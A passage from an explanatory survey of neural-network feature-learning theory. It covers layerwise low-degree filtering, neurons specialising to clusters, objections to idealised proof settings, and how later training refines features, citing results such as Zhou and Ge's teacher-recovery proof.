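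An intervention gives more direct evidence that fast-growing directions block others. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network, finds the strongest singular directions of its weights, and removes them from the gradient in later rounds of training. The later rounds learned complex features that ordinary training had missed, and the method used no information about which feature was the shortcut.

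### Layers as filters

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* extends the account to deep networks by treating each layer as a filter. Let z be the output of the layer below, or the input x for the first layer. Apart from a linear term, a neuron's early growth depends on the matrix

C = average of y z zᵀ over the training examples

If an eigenvector of C has eigenvalue κ, the neuron's component along it is multiplied by exp(cκt) in time t, where c depends on the neuron's initial state. Because c can be positive or negative, the directions with the largest |κ| come to dominate the layer. For y = x₁x₂, C has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1) in the first two coordinates, and zero in every other direction. The layer therefore amplifies only these two directions, which are the cluster directions of XOR.

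The theory then applies a random nonlinear function to the selected directions and repeats the procedure one layer up. For example, if the label is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, the first layer can detect the pairs x₁x₂ and x₃x₄. The next layer receives functions that contain these pairs, so the product of all four entries is now a product of only two terms.

In a solvable two-level example, a fixed kernel needs at least about d⁴ examples to beat chance, while the filter needs about d^2.5. At d = 100, that is 10⁸ examples versus 10⁵. The theory also predicts how many examples are needed for each direction to stand out from sampling noise. On CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, the measured directions stabilised at close to the predicted numbers of examples.

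The derivation assumes that layers train one after another from the bottom, each starting with much smaller weights than the one below. Under this assumption, a network cannot learn the label x₁x₂x₃x₄ because C is zero at the first layer, yet Barak and colleagues' small networks learned it when all layers trained together. On CIFAR-10, training one layer at a time moved each layer towards the predicted features while that layer was training, but these distinct steps disappeared when all layers trained together. The evidence therefore supports the theory better for layerwise training than for ordinary training.

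### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

Describing the features a network needs sometimes takes more than a single set of directions. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* studies data whose inputs form K clusters, and the label depends on a different direction in each cluster, so a network has to learn both the directions and which cluster each one applies to.

Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that every neuron in a two-layer ReLU network turns towards the plane containing one cluster's centre and that cluster's predictive direction. The theorem assumes the population gradient, tiny hidden weights, output weights of zero and the same cubic function in every cluster. Each neuron is equally likely to turn towards any cluster's plane, so with 25 clusters, about 200 neurons give a 99% chance that every cluster gets at least one.

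Ordinary training produced only part of this specialisation. With 25 clusters, 60 inputs and 4,096 neurons, about 16% of the active ReLU neurons had an alignment of at least 0.9 with one cluster's plane. With the smoother GELU activation, the figure was 78%, though far fewer neurons were active. Randomly oriented weights almost never reached an alignment of 0.9. An aligned neuron may still respond to several clusters. About two thirds of the specialised ReLU neurons got most of their squared activation from their own cluster.

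Specialisation could also reduce the number of examples a network needs. For a similar task, Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that a network needs a number of examples polynomial in K, while a kernel method that uses one shared set of directions needs a number that grows faster than any polynomial in K. However, the proof concerns the best-fitting network with weights of limited size, and does not show that gradient descent finds it.

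### Objections to the idealised settings

A fair objection is that researchers built most of these data sets to contain a clean signal. The best reply so far comes from work on text, where Im and colleagues express a transformer's first updates in terms of the statistics of whatever text it trains on. For images, the evidence is mostly experimental, and the proofs still rely on artificial clusters, patches or patterns.

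Some results now cover networks with more than two layers, but only under restrictive conditions. The proofs by Dai and Bruna and by Im and colleagues require a specially structured task or apply to only a few training steps, and the filtering theory requires the layers to be trained one after another.

Many proofs also fix the output weights or train them separately. Glasgow removed this restriction for XOR in 2023, and LaBonte and Muthukumar kept both layers training after adding a shortcut. Their work also follows training through to the final predictions, which answers the objection that a proof of early growth may not establish anything about test accuracy.

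Hu and colleagues, Frei and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues dropped the assumption of fresh samples in several settings by analysing fixed training sets. The assumption matters because, as Dandi and colleagues showed, reusing examples can make it easy to find directions that are otherwise hard to find.

At realistic sizes, the evidence for this mechanism comes from simulations, because the theorems require impractically large networks or batches. For 100 inputs and an initial scale of 0.01, LaBonte and Muthukumar's conditions require more than 2,000 neurons and batches of about ten billion examples, even with every unspecified constant set to 1. Their simulation showed the predicted phases with 10 neurons and batches of 5,000. Shi and colleagues' theorem requires a width of at least order k¹²/ε^1.5 to reach an error of ε. For k = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is several billion neurons, while their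 simulation used a few hundred.

### Can later training change the features?

The early phase may not determine the features of the finished network. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, studied a setting in which a small ReLU network, the teacher, labels Gaussian inputs. As in Damian and colleagues' method, one gradient step moves the neurons of the network being trained close to the subspace that contains the teacher's weight vectors, but they still point in many directions within that subspace.

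Their algorithm next adjusts the sizes of the neurons while keeping their directions fixed. It then trains both layers by gradient descent, halving the weight decay in stages. Zhou and Ge prove that this final training phase recovers the teacher once the loss is below a threshold. In the limit of zero error, every neuron either points exactly along one of the teacher's neurons or shrinks to zero.

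This late learning affects how wide the network must be. If the neurons keep their random directions in an r-dimensional subspace, the number of neurons needed to reach an error ε grows like a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to r. If their directions continue to improve, the required width depends only on the teacher. A proof that assumes the hidden layer is frozen after one step therefore leaves out part of what the network can learn.

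Whether later training can also correct a poor early choice depends on the remaining gradient. The XOR signal can overtake a shortcut because examples where the shortcut fails keep contributing to the gradient. Near a saddle, negative curvature can reveal further directions. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's model, too little gradient remains for the losing feature to catch up.

Zhou and Ge could not follow joint training from the early phase to the late one, so their algorithm holds the directions fixed in between. The 2026 proof by Zhou, Xu and colleagues covers more of that middle period when the hidden directions are mutually perpendicular.
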